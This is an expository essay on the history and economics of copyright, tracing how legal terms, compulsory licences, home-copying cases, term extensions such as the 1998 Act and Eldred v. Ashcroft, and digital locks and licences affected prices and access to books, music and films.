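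The London booksellers immediately asked Parliament for 14 more years of protection. Their bill passed the Commons but stalled in the Lords, after booksellers from Edinburgh, Glasgow, York and London itself petitioned against it. In 1775 Oxford and Cambridge asked for a perpetual right in books that authors had given them, and got it within weeks. Deazley reads the contrast as evidence that Parliament cared more about learning than property. But the London booksellers, unlike the universities, also faced organised rivals who earned their living from reprints. Boyle's account, in which owners win stronger rights at the public's expense, works less well when another industry stands to lose.

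### Prices and readers after 1774

St Clair's evidence for the years after the 1774 decision comes largely from publishers' and printers' records. Daniel Defoe's *Robinson Crusoe* had sold well since 1719, but it sold more copies in about five years after the decision than in all the decades before. Within 25 years of the decision, Shakespeare's works had sold more copies than in the previous century and a half. Abridgements and anthologies also returned in large numbers. Mechanisation cannot explain the growth, because printers still made all these books by hand, with methods little changed since Gutenberg. St Clair attributes it to the change in the law.

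He makes a similar argument with two bestselling poems from the early nineteenth century. Walter Scott's *The Lady of the Lake* was under copyright. Its publisher sold it first to people who would pay the most, then brought out cheaper editions.

| | *The Lady of the Lake* | *Don Juan* |
|---|---|---|
| Could the publisher enforce copyright? | Yes | No |
| First price | 42 shillings | 57 shillings |
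| Lowest price in the period | 9 shillings | 5 shillings |
| Time taken | 15 years | Under 2 years |
| Copies sold | Tens of thousands | Several hundred thousand |

The Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, would not enforce copyright in Byron's *Don Juan* because he thought the book harmful, and cheap pirate editions followed. He had done the same to *Wat Tyler*, a radical play that Robert Southey wrote in his youth and later tried to suppress. St Clair estimates that *Wat Tyler* sold two or three times as many copies as all of Southey's other works combined, according to the London Review of Books. Scandal also sells books, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of losing copyright. But scandal alone would have given a publisher with exclusive rights a reason to keep the price high.

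Tiihonen, Lahti and Tolonen (2024), in *Print culture and economic constraints*, combined bibliographic records with data on incomes in eighteenth-century Britain. They found no evidence that legislation lowered book prices in general, and concluded that probably only better-off households bought new books regularly. This is a serious objection to the claim that the law made books cheap, but less so to the narrower claim that it made old titles cheap, since new books remained in copyright after 1774 and may have kept the average price up. Publishers could also have kept prices high by agreement after losing the legal right. St Clair himself says that demand before the Romantic period was steep, meaning that a lower price brought in few extra buyers. Some of the later growth must therefore have come from a larger reading public, not only from the Lords' ruling.

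More direct evidence about price comes from 1814, when Parliament lengthened copyright again. *Dead poets' property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) found that doubling the term was associated with a rise of roughly 50 percent in book prices. Overall, the evidence supports St Clair on the direction of copyright's effect on the prices of particular books, but not a general collapse in prices after 1774.

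### A country without foreign copyright

The United States left foreign authors' books unprotected for much longer. Its first federal copyright law, in 1790, protected only citizens and residents, and allowed Americans to reprint books by foreigners. Publishers in New York and Philadelphia sold cheap editions of British novels, and Charles Dickens complained about the practice on his American tour of 1842. American readers paid less for British books, but American authors had to compete with novels on which publishers owed no royalties.

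Even without copyright, publishers paid some foreign authors for early proofs so that they could reach the shops first, and leading firms often refrained from reprinting a book that another had announced. The economist Arnold Plant, in *The Economic Aspects of Copyright in Books* (1934), cited evidence given to a British royal commission in the 1870s that some English authors had earned more from American sales, without copyright, than from royalties at home. This supports Boldrin and Levine's argument that a first sale can be worth a good deal even when anyone may copy the work. The argument applies best to famous authors, though, and the custom of not reprinting announced books worked only as long as newcomers respected it.

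Congress extended copyright to foreigners in 1891, provided that their books were typeset in the United States. The condition protected American printers, who would otherwise have lost the work of resetting British books. Here, too, authors' rights depended on what the industries that made the copies would accept.

### Piano rolls and the two-cent fee

A player piano plays music from a roll of perforated paper, so a household could hear a song without anyone knowing how to play it. In 1902, American factories made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls, and the makers generally paid composers nothing. The music publisher White-Smith sued the Apollo Company for selling rolls of two White-Smith songs.

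In *White-Smith v Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled for Apollo. The justices held that a copy of a piece of music had to be something a person could read as music, and almost nobody could read the holes in a piano roll. They treated the roll as part of the machine. Justice Holmes agreed with the result because of earlier decisions and the wording of the statute, but he thought that, in principle, anything that mechanically reproduced the sounds ought to count as a copy. The ruling also supported the phonograph companies' argument for not paying composers.

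Congress could have left the ruling in place or given composers full control. Its members worried that full control would let the Aeolian Company, the largest maker of player pianos, deny the most popular songs to its competitors. Aeolian had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers in the hope that the law would change. The Copyright Act of 1909 therefore gave composers a right over mechanical reproduction but attached a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use a work for a set fee without the owner's permission. A composer could still refuse to allow a first recording, but once one was allowed, anyone could make their own roll or disc of the song for two cents a copy.

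The novel used earlier illustrates the effect. It costs $60 to write, and 20 readers would pay between nothing and $20 for it. If copying is free and any seller may copy the novel for a fee to the publisher, competition pushes the price down to the fee.

| Rule | Price | Readers | Publisher's income | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher may refuse everyone | $10 | 10 | $100 | $50 |
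| Anyone may copy for $3.68 | $3.68 | About 16 | $60 | $7 |
| Anyone may copy for $2 | $2 | 18 | $36 | $2 |
| Anyone may copy for nothing | $0 | 20 | $0 | $0 |

A fee of $3.68 just covers the cost of writing the novel and lets six more people read it than full control does. A $2 fee would be low enough for even more readers, but it wouldn't cover that cost, so the novel would never be written. Whoever sets the fee needs to know what readers would pay and what the work cost, but usually knows neither. Congress left the legal rate for recording a song at two cents until 1978, while consumer prices rose more than sixfold. Record companies could also bargain for less, so the legal rate was a ceiling on what composers earned.

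This outcome falls between free copying and tight control, because owners keep a right to payment but lose the right to refuse permission. It let thousands of performers record songs that others had already made famous, and it kept any one manufacturer from gaining exclusive control of the repertoire. It applied to songs but not to recorded performances, which had no federal protection until 1972, when pirated tapes had become a problem for the record companies.

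### Home video

The video recorder brought copying into private homes. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976, soon after it began selling its Betamax machine in the United States. They argued that people who taped films from television infringed copyright, and that Sony was liable because it sold them the recorders.

The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony v Universal* (1984). Surveys by both sides showed that most owners of video recorders taped programmes to watch them once at a more convenient time. The majority held that this was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, because the studios had broadcast the programmes free and had not shown that they lost money. It also held that a company may sell a copying machine if the machine can be put to substantial uses that do not infringe copyright. Some copyright owners, including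 sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, did not object to home taping.

The four dissenters thought that taping whole programmes was not fair use. The appeals court, which had ruled for the studios, had suggested that Sony could pay a continuing royalty instead of withdrawing the machine, which would have resembled the 1909 compromise. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, copyright owners could neither forbid home taping for later viewing nor charge for it. Proposals in Congress for a royalty on recorders and tapes failed.

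The studios profited from the video recorder, which they had tried to stop. By the late 1980s they earned more from selling films on cassette than from American cinemas. This history is behind Boyle's suspicion that cheaper copying can help owners even when it weakens their control. But most viewers did not tape everything, and a tape of a broadcast was a poor substitute for a rented film, so we can infer less from this case about a technology that gives everyone a perfect copy of every work.

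### Levies on blank media

Germany chose to charge for home copying. Its highest civil court had held in 1955 that private tape recording infringed composers' rights, but suing people for home taping was impractical. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers, wanted shops to record the identity of tape recorder buyers. The court refused in 1964 because enforcement would intrude on private life. In 1965 the legislature allowed private copying and made manufacturers pay a levy on recording equipment, which it extended to blank tapes in 1985. Many other European countries adopted similar schemes.

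A levy reduces the cost of enforcement, because a few manufacturers pay instead of millions of households. But the payment has little to do with the copying. Someone who buys a tape to record a child's first words pays the same as someone who copies an album, and the collecting societies have to estimate whose music people copied before they can divide the money. In 2010 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in *Padawan*, a Spanish case, that countries could not apply such levies indiscriminately to equipment that businesses bought for purposes other than private copying.

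The United States adopted a narrow version in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, after digital tape made it possible to copy music without losing quality. Makers and importers pay 2 percent of the price of digital audio recorders and 3 percent of the price of blank digital audio media. In return, copyright owners cannot sue people for using these products to make private copies of music. The Act loosened the law for households but tightened technical controls by requiring the recorders to include a system that blocks copies of copies.

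### Scores on the five measures

The scores below compare each wave with what came before it, in England for print and in the United States for recording.

| Measure | Print, 1450 to about 1800 | Recording, 1900 to 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and length of legal rights | Tighter: from no exclusive rights to permanent ones, then looser when the Lords enforced time limits in 1774 | Mixed: new rights over rolls, discs and recordings, but a compulsory licence for songs and no control over taping television to watch later |
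| Contract terms | Little change for readers, who owned their books; tighter within the trade | Little change for buyers; the 1909 licence defeated Aeolian's exclusive contracts |
| Technical controls | None | None for most of the period; tighter for digital audio recorders from 1992 |
| Enforcement | Tighter under the Stationers and Chancery, looser after 1774 | Looser in the home, with lawsuits aimed at manufacturers |
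| Access and price | Much wider over the whole period, with a long delay for old books | Much wider |

Access improved with both printing and recording even as owners gained rights, but most readers benefited late. According to the London Review of Books, book production in Britain barely grew in the first three-quarters of the eighteenth century, though population and real incomes both rose. Copyright owners of old books used the courts to keep control for more than forty years after their statutory rights had expired. After 1909, recording companies and player piano makers did not have to wait, because they could use a song for two cents as soon as someone else had recorded it.

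## Why did copyright last longer as copying got cheaper?

The first American copyright act, passed in 1790, borrowed its terms from the Statute of Anne and protected works for at most 28 years. An American novelist's copyright now lasts until 70 years after the novelist's death, and a film studio's usually lasts 95 years from release. Over the same two centuries, copying a text went from setting type by hand to sending a file. Longer terms are an odd response to faster copying, because copiers do the most damage in a work's first years, when it earns most of its money, and adding decades at the end does nothing to stop copying in those years.

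### From 28 years to 95

| Act | Longest term for a new work | Value compared with a copyright that never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 28 years (14 + 14) | 85% |
| 1831 | 42 years (28 + 14) | 94% |
| 1909 | 56 years (28 + 28) | 98% |
| 1976 | Author's life + 50 years, or 75 years for works made for hire | 99.4% |
| 1998 | Author's life + 70 years, or 95 years for works made for hire | 99.8% |

A work made for hire is one that an employee creates for an employer, who owns the copyright. The last column is calculated for a work that earns the same amount every year, at an interest rate of 7 percent. For the last two acts, it is based on the 75-year and 95-year terms. Each act after 1790 also gave the longer term to works already in copyright. Between 1962 and 1974, Congress passed nine short extensions, which kept old copyrights from expiring until it finished the general revision of 1976.

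The table understates the change for most works. Before 1978, a copyright expired after 28 years unless the owner paid a few dollars to renew it for a second term. *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002), a paper by seventeen economists who opposed the 1998 extension, cites a study that found a renewal rate below 15 percent. At that rate, the average registered work stayed in copyright for about 32 years at most. The 1976 Act dropped renewal for new works, so they all get the full term, whether or not anyone still wants it.

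International agreements also pushed countries toward longer copyright terms. The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that a group of mostly European countries signed in 1886, has required a minimum of life plus 50 years since 1948. The United States adopted that term in 1976 and joined in 1989. The TRIPS agreement of 1994, which binds every member of the World Trade Organization, took over Berne's minimum terms and backed them with trade sanctions. Under both agreements, members can lengthen their terms but cannot cut them below the minimum.

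To comply, Congress restored copyright in 1994 to foreign works that Americans had been free to use, such as Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf*, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *Golan v Holder* (2012). According to *Eldred Golan and their Aftermath* (2024), the 1998 extension for twenty years kept anything then in copyright from entering the public domain, the body of works that nobody owns. It did not remove any works already there.

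### Who asked for another twenty years

In 1993 the European Union told its members to protect works for the author's life plus 70 years, the term Germany already had. The Berne Convention lets a country protect a foreign work for no longer than the work is protected at home, and the EU told its members to apply this "rule of the shorter term". American works would therefore lose their European copyright up to twenty years before European works did. Marybeth Peters, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, told a House subcommittee in 1995 that Congress was considering life plus 70 "because Europe has gone that way".

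American owners wanted the extension too. Disney "lobbied hard" for it, according to Li and colleagues, because its copyright in *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that introduced Mickey Mouse, would have run out in 2003. The Songwriters Guild suggested a copyright that never ended. Bob Dylan, Don Henley, Carlos Santana and Quincy Jones testified that fair payment for themselves and their heirs was an incentive to create. Jack Valenti, who ran the film studios' trade association, argued that "A public domain work is an orphan", as quoted on the law review site Jotwell, meaning that nobody would look after an old film unless somebody owned it. Congress named the act after Sonny Bono, the singer and congressman who had died that January. His widow told the House that he had wanted copyright to last forever.

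Senator Orrin Hatch did make an argument based on technology, saying that the growth of communications media had greatly lengthened the commercial life of works and that the copyright term had not kept up. Cable television and video cassettes had given old films new buyers. In the earlier novel example, the right to exclude became worth four times as much when the cost of a copy fell from $10 to nothing, and cheaper distribution raises the value of old rights in the same way. Justice Stephen Breyer later estimated that books, songs and films between 55 and 75 years old still earned about $400 million a year in royalties, although only about 2 percent of copyrights that old earned anything. Twenty more years would therefore move several billion dollars to their owners. United Airlines alone had paid $500,000 to use George Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue*, from 1924.

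### What twenty more years are worth

A dollar that arrives in many years is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn interest. At 7 percent a year, a dollar paid *n* years from now has a present value of 1/1.07ⁿ, and an income of $1 a year for *T* years has a present value of (1 − 1.07⁻ᵀ)/0.07. That is $14.20 for 75 years and $14.26 for 95 years, so the extra twenty years add less than seven cents, or 0.47 percent.

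Akerlof and colleagues give the same figure for works made for hire. In their main example, an author lives for 30 years after writing a book, so the term goes from 80 years to 100 and the figure is 0.33 percent. The table shows how much the answer depends on the interest rate. The economists calculated the rows for 5 percent and above, and the first row uses the same formula.

| Interest rate | Gain from 75 to 95 years | Gain from 80 to 100 years |
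|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 1.65% | 1.28% |
| 7% | 0.47% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 0.07% | 0.04% |

A 3 percent rate would suit a very safe income, but royalties are not that safe. Assuming a constant income also overstates the benefit of the extension. If royalties fall by 5 percent a year, the gain from extending the term from 75 to 95 years drops to about 0.01 percent at 7 percent interest.

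Extending copyright on works that already exist has no effect on the decision to create them. Suppose twenty new readers want the novel every year, and it earns its publisher $100 a year while under copyright. An author deciding whether to write it gains $6.63 from a twenty-year extension. A publisher whose copyright is about to expire gains $1,059 from the same extension, which also causes $530 in deadweight loss. Owners of old works therefore had about 160 times as much reason to lobby as people considering making new ones.

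These percentages measure the reward, not how many works it leads to, so defenders of the extension can argue that a small reward might still lead to many more works. In the example, though, the reward changes the decision only for a novel that costs between $1,420 and $1,426 to write, and few works are likely to fall in that range.

Valenti's argument about upkeep is more serious. Akerlof and colleagues answer that few works are still worth investing in after 75 years, that trademark law already protects brands, and that a new translation gets its own copyright. This answer is weakest for old films, which are expensive to restore and can be copied by anyone once the copyright ends. But extending every copyright is a costly way to pay for restoring a few films.

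Trade reciprocity gave Congress a better reason to extend copyright. Without the extension, American owners would have lost some European royalties twenty years earlier. The economists call this extra income a windfall and point out that it does not lower the price for American readers, who must also pay American owners for longer. The act also matched European terms only partly, since American works made for hire got 95 years, while comparable European rights ranged from 50 years to life plus 70. Reciprocity explains why a Congress that counted export earnings would vote for the act, but it isn't evidence that the act led to more books or films.

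### Eldred v. Ashcroft

Eric Eldred put old books online for anyone to read free. He and others who relied on public domain works sued, and the economists filed their brief in support. The Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights "for limited Times" in order to "promote the Progress of Science", a word that then meant knowledge in general. The plaintiffs accepted life plus 70 years for new works and objected only to adding years to existing copyrights.

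The challengers to the Copyright Term Extension Act lost seven to two at the Supreme Court in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "limited" in the Constitution's copyright clause means kept within bounds, and that Congress may change a limit after setting it. She reasoned that Congress had always included existing works when it lengthened the term, so authors could expect any later extension as part of the original bargain. The Court asked only whether Congress had acted rationally, "however debatable or arguably unwise" its choice, and found that matching Europe's term and encouraging owners to restore old works were rational aims. Ginsburg also rejected the claim that the act violated freedom of speech, because copyright leaves facts and ideas free and allows fair use.

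Sprigman (2003), who had predicted the opposite result, disputed the majority's history in *The Supreme Court's Copyright Extension Decision*. He argued that the 1790 Act replaced rights that authors had held under state law and did not lengthen any federal copyright. His argument weakens the oldest precedent for extension but does not affect the acts of 1831, 1909 and 1976.

Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, compared copyrights with patents. The public grants an inventor a temporary monopoly and gets free use of the invention afterwards. Stevens thought that if the government lengthened a patent after granting it, this would be as unfair to people who had planned to use the invention as shortening it would be to the inventor. He called extensions of existing copyrights a "gratuitous transfer of wealth" from the public.

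Breyer went further than the plaintiffs and would have struck down the longer term for new works as well. Using the economists' assumptions, he calculated that a 1 percent chance of earning $100 a year for twenty years, starting 75 years from now, is worth less than seven cents today. The new term was worth more than 99.8 percent of a perpetual one, so he did not think it was practically limited. Ginsburg doubted that the framers had thought "in terms of the calculator rather than the calendar". She replied that by Breyer's method the 1976 term was worth 99.4 percent of a perpetual one, the 1909 term 97.7 percent and the 1831 term 94.1 percent.

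This is a strong legal reply, because Breyer gave no percentage at which a term stops being limited. But it also supports the economists' argument. If 42 years already gave authors about 94 percent of the greatest possible reward, the aim of encouraging them can explain very little of the lengthening since 1831.

Breyer also objected that anyone who wants to reproduce a copyrighted work has to find the owner and ask, even when the work earns nothing and the owner would not mind. By his figures, the extension covered about 49 old copyrights that earned no royalties for each one that still did. He expected about 350,000 works aged 75 or more to be in copyright by 2018. Computers were making it cheap to put a whole library online, but they did little to cut the cost of tracing a dead author's heirs. He therefore concluded, contrary to Hatch, that new technology was a reason not to extend the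 term.

### What longer terms did

The effect of modern copyright extensions is hard to measure because owners of the most valuable works lobby for them, and very few works are still on sale when their copyright ends. Of 10,027 books published in 1930, fewer than 2 percent were in print in 2001. Economists have therefore looked for older changes in the law that happened more or less by accident.

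Li and colleagues studied how Britain's Copyright Act of 1814 affected book prices. Parliament meant to clarify which libraries should receive free copies of new books, but a member who was himself an author got longer terms added. If an author had died within 14 years of the first edition, the copyright now lasted 28 years instead of 14. If the author had outlived those 14 years, it lasted for the rest of the author's life instead of 28 years, which made little difference at the life expectancies of the time. They compared how prices changed for the two groups, so that anything affecting all books, such as cheaper paper or more readers, would cancel out. This comparison gave the 50 percent rise in the price of dead authors' books mentioned earlier. Prices rose because a longer term lets the publisher put off the cheap editions, as in the staged pricing St Clair described for *The Lady of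 the Lake*. Other research using publishers' contracts found that authors benefited too, because publishers paid them more when copyrights became stronger.

The result does not carry over directly to 1998. At 7 percent interest, extending a term from 14 years to 28 raises the present value of a constant income by 39 percent, but extending it from 75 to 95 adds less than half a percent. Modern evidence on prices is also mixed. One comparison of bestsellers published before and after the 1923 American copyright cut-off found no overall difference in price, and another found higher prices for those in copyright.

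The evidence on availability is clearer, and it is relevant to Valenti's argument about orphans. For *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared*, Heald (2014) took a random sample of 2,266 new fiction books for sale on Amazon. More of them dated from the 1880s than from the 1980s, although publishers brought out about eight times as many books in the 1980s. Reason's *Disappearing Books* quotes a similar gap of more than three to one between the 1850s and the 1950s. Public domain works made up 72 percent of the editions.

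The Illusion of More's *Don't Blame Disposability on Copyright* objects that drawing book numbers at random overrepresents public domain books, because each has far more editions, though it acknowledges that Heald made some allowance for this. Heald found about four times as many editions per title in the public domain, so public domain works would make up nearer two-fifths of distinct titles than 72 percent. The objection matters less for another finding, which Biasi and Moser report from Heald and a second researcher. Books slightly less than 95 years old, and so still in copyright, are less likely to be on sale than slightly older books. Age can hardly explain that difference, since the younger books should be easier to find.

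Old hit songs are an exception and are widely available on iTunes and YouTube. Heald suggests that two court cases explain the contrast. In a case about music, the court held that an old film licence also covered video cassettes. In the other, the court held that old publishing contracts did not cover e-books, so a publisher who wanted to sell an old title as an e-book had to make a new deal with the author or the heirs. For books in copyright, the cost of making that deal could keep a title off sale long after copying it became almost free.

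In *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, Biasi and Moser (2021) studied what happens to later research when copyright stops keeping a book expensive. In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights and began licensing American publishers to reprint German science books. The licences lasted only six months, so a publisher that charged too much risked losing the book to a rival. The average price fell by 25 percent, and one handbook of biological methods went from $128 to $84.50.

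English-speaking scientists could then buy these books more cheaply, but scientists writing in other languages gained no direct benefit. The licences did not cover similar books with Swiss owners, because Switzerland was neutral. Biasi and Moser made both comparisons at once and estimated that English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by 67 percent, or about one extra citation per book every five years. By 1956 both rich and poor libraries held the reprints, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Citations rose more in mathematics than in chemistry, which fits the explanation that cheaper books led to more citations, since chemists also need laboratories.

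The publishers paid royalties to the American government, so the scheme resembled the compulsory licence for piano rolls more than free copying. Because the German scientists could not have foreseen it, it also doesn't show whether they would have written the books under weaker copyright. A study of Italian opera by Michela Giorcelli and Petra Moser is more useful on that question. Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to some Italian states decades before others, which allowed them to compare the states. As Biasi and Moser summarise the results, basic copyright raised the number and quality of new operas, but extensions did not. The present-value calculation predicts the same pattern. At 7 percent interest, the first 14 years of a constant perpetual income account for 61 percent of its present value, and each later year adds less than the one before.

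On the five measures, the 1998 Act made legal rights last longer and left contract terms, technical controls and enforcement unchanged, although Congress passed a separate law the same month to give digital locks legal protection. Access narrowed for works from 1923 onwards, most of all for those that earned their owners nothing.

### Why the terms stopped growing

The twenty years ended on January 1, 2019, when works published in 1923 entered the United States public domain. According to the blog Everybody's Libraries, it was the first time since 1998 that a full year's worth of published works had done so. Congress had not seriously considered extending copyright again. The trade associations for films and recorded music had said in 2018 that they were not seeking another extension, and the Authors Guild opposed one.

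The reasons Congress did not extend copyright again are partly inferred. Europe had not lengthened its term again, and under the rule of the shorter term, extra years of American copyright would have earned nothing there, so the strongest argument for the 1998 extension no longer applied. Opponents were also better organised. In 1998 they had been mostly librarians, scholars and small publishers. By 2012 Google, Wikipedia and millions of their users had helped to defeat two bills against online piracy, and any sponsor of an extension could expect the same campaign. Finally, the best-known owners had other ways to protect their characters. *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain in 2024, but Disney still holds its trademarks and the copyrights in later versions of Mickey Mouse.

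Other countries have continued to lengthen copyright terms as part of larger trade agreements, much as Congress lengthened the American term after Europe did. Japan went from life plus 50 years to life plus 70 in 2018, Canada did the same in 2022, and New Zealand has promised the EU that it will follow. In the United States, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2022 would have cut the term to 56 years, but Congress did not pass it.

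The copyright terms set in 1998 remain in force in 2026. Works published in 1930, including William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, entered the American public domain on January 1, along with sound recordings from 1925. Works published in 1931 are due to follow on January 1, 2027. Copyright in works that individual authors have created since 1978 lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so the first of them will not enter the public domain until 2049.

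## Did digital locks and licences succeed in restricting use?

In October 1998, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which made it illegal to break many of the digital locks on copyrighted works. Sellers of paper books had always given up most control over the copies they sold. Sellers of files could now keep more control by locking a file and licensing it instead of selling it. Locks and licences have since stopped buyers from doing much of what they used to do with their copies, such as reselling and lending them. They have done less to stop determined copiers, and the record companies gave up locking downloads within a few years.

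### Why a lock needs a law

DRM usually works by encryption. The seller scrambles the file so that nobody can read it without a long secret number, called a key, and sends the key only to approved devices and apps. The app unscrambles the file as the customer uses it, but keeps the key hidden. It also applies the seller's rules, such as blocking a library e-book after 21 days or limiting a film to five devices.

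The customer still has to see the page or hear the song, so a skilled person can usually make an unlocked copy, and further copies cost as little as before. Owners therefore asked for a law against breaking locks.

Digital locks first gained legal protection by treaty. In December 1996, governments adopted two treaties at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, one for authors and one for performers and record producers. Article 11 of the authors' treaty requires "adequate legal protection" against breaking locks that restrict acts not authorised by the author or permitted by law.

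Section 1201 of the American copyright statute, which the DMCA added, distinguishes locks that control access to a work from locks that control copying. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) sets out the rules for each.

| | Access lock | Copy lock |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking it | Illegal | Legal in itself, though the copying may infringe copyright |
| Making or supplying tools to break it | Illegal | Illegal |

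Many locks, including the one on DVDs, control both access and copying, so the stricter rule for access locks applies to them. The treaty links protection to copyright, but section 1201 does not say that people may break an access lock for a legal purpose. American appeals courts disagree about whether breaking one is illegal when no copyright is infringed. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), one court refused to let a maker of garage door openers use the law against a rival's remote control, because people who open their own garages do not infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, another court held that breaking an access lock is illegal even without infringement.

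Congress lets the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grant exemptions every three years for uses that the ban would otherwise harm. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office consults, gives as examples film studies classes, vehicle repair, security research and unlocking phones to change carriers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) reports that the Librarian adopted more than two dozen exemptions that year, but granted new requests in only three of seven classes.

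Exemptions that let people break digital locks expire unless someone asks to renew them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office received 43 renewal petitions in 2026 and intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Opponents objected to that exemption, so its supporters must argue for it again from the beginning.

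An exemption also covers only breaking the lock. Only Congress can add exceptions to the ban on supplying tools. A film lecturer may therefore be allowed to copy a scene for a class, but nobody may sell her the program she needs. The exemptions mostly help people who can break the lock themselves or know someone who can.

The Copyright Office defends the law as a way to encourage owners to release their works digitally, and locks do make some cheap offers possible. In the earlier example, a reader who would pay only $4 for the novel would not buy the file at $10. With a lock, the publisher can rent it to that reader for a week at $4 without giving away a permanent copy. But the same lock also restricts the customer who paid $10 and thought she owned the file.

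### From a sale to a licence

Early in the twentieth century, the publisher Bobbs-Merrill printed a notice in the novel *The Castaway* that no dealer was licensed to sell it for less than a dollar. Macy's sold it for 89 cents. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that copyright gave the publisher no control over the price of copies it had already sold, and Congress put the rule into the 1909 Copyright Act. Under this first-sale doctrine, people who own a paper book may resell it, lend it or give it away without permission.

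Software companies avoided the first-sale doctrine by licensing their programs. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a man had resold second-hand discs of the design program AutoCAD on eBay. A federal appeals court ruled against him because Autodesk's terms made the original customer a licensee rather than an owner and did not allow the customer to transfer the discs.

Owning a downloaded file does not give buyers much freedom to resell it either. ReDigi, a company that opened in 2011, let people resell songs they had bought from Apple's iTunes store. Its software moved each song to ReDigi's server in small pieces, deleting each piece from the seller's computer as it went, so that two complete copies never existed. In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the song on the server was still a new copy, and that first sale limits a copyright owner's right to control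 distribution but not the right to control copying. The judges also noted that a used file is as good as a new one, so resellers would compete with the record company for the same customers. They suggested that a seller could still lawfully sell a thumb drive full of songs, but this would not support much of a second-hand market.

European law reaches a similar result for e-books. An agreed statement to the 1996 authors' treaty limits its distribution right to copies that can circulate as "tangible objects". The European Union's Court of Justice relied on that statement in 2019 when it ruled against Tom Kabinet, a Dutch site for second-hand e-books. In 2012, however, it had allowed people to resell software downloads.

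Libraries tried to extend their right to lend printed books to digital copies. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, scanned printed books that it or its partners owned and lent the scans with digital locks, to one reader at a time for each paper copy. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed libraries, it dropped that limit for about three months. Four publishers, led by Hachette, sued over 127 books. The appeals court in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) ruled against the Archive's lending, even with the one-reader limit. It accepted that the Archive was not acting commercially but held that whole-book scans served the same purpose as the publishers' own e-books and could replace them. The Archive said it had to withdraw more than 500,000 books.

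Libraries that want to lend recent e-books therefore depend on the publishers' licences, with the expiry dates and loan limits described earlier. Maryland passed a law in 2021 that required publishers to offer libraries reasonable terms, but a federal judge blocked it the next year because copyright is a matter for Congress.

Readers who buy from a shop have less control too. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles and refunded them after learning that the seller had no right to publish it. Until February 26, 2025, Amazon let customers download their Kindle books to a computer and move them to a Kindle by cable. Customers must now get these books through a Kindle or a Kindle app. The law did not change, and the downloads already had locks, but customers lost a simple way to keep their own backup. Since January 2026, Amazon has let buyers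 download books as ordinary EPUB or PDF files if the authors choose not to use DRM.

California responded to the confusion about ownership by regulating the word "buy". Since January 1, 2025, sellers may use it for a licensed digital good only if the customer acknowledges receiving a licence or the seller clearly states that the good is licensed. The law exempts subscriptions and permanent downloads that work offline. Buyers seem to misunderstand what they get. Aaron Perzanowski and Chris Jay Hoofnagle surveyed nearly 1,300 online shoppers for *What We Buy When We Buy Now* (2017) and found that many thought a "buy now" button gave them the same rights as a physical purchase. A short notice corrected many of them, but such a notice does not change the licence terms.

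### What happened when record companies dropped their locks

In February 2007 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, pointed out that online stores had sold fewer than 2 billion locked songs in 2006, while record companies had sold more than 20 billion songs on CDs without locks. Anyone who wanted an unlocked song could copy it from a CD. Two months later EMI, the smallest of the four major record companies, announced that it would drop digital locks from its whole catalogue. The other three finished doing so in April 2009.

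The two-year gap gave economists a natural experiment. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, Zhang (2014) tracked digital sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before 2007. After April 2007, sales of EMI's albums rose by about 10 percent relative to those of the other companies. Barney Wragg, who ran digital operations at EMI, told her that the company had seen about the same increase.

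The journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* reports a 40 percent gain for lower-selling albums and no benefit for top sellers. The 2014 draft reported a 30 percent gain for albums that sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The result for hits is also imprecise. For albums that had sold more than a million copies, the draft's range of plausible effects runs from a fall of about 32 percent to a rise of about 23 percent.

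Zhang thinks that people discovered unfamiliar music when friends could share it. Her best evidence comes from artists such as Al Green, who had also released albums with other companies. When EMI unlocked its albums, these artists' less popular albums from other companies also sold more, although those albums had not changed. Apple initially sold EMI's unlocked songs at higher sound quality and a higher price, $1.29 instead of 99 cents. Better sound might explain some of EMI's gain, but not why people bought more of an artist's albums from other companies.

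If listeners bought EMI's albums instead of its rivals', the comparison also overstates what the industry gained once every company had dropped its locks.

Locks can also lose sales by annoying people who pay. *Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (2011), by Dinah Vernik, Devavrat Purohit and Preyas Desai, models DRM as making unauthorised copying harder but also making the legal product worse, so that removing it can reduce copying. Suppose a lock makes the novel worth $2 less to every reader. The publisher's best price falls from $10 to $9, nine people buy, and profit falls from $100 to $81. The lock raises profit only if more than 19 percent of readers, at every level of interest, would otherwise take a free copy and the lock stops them all. Unlocked CDs were widely sold, so locks on music downloads had little chance of stopping that many.

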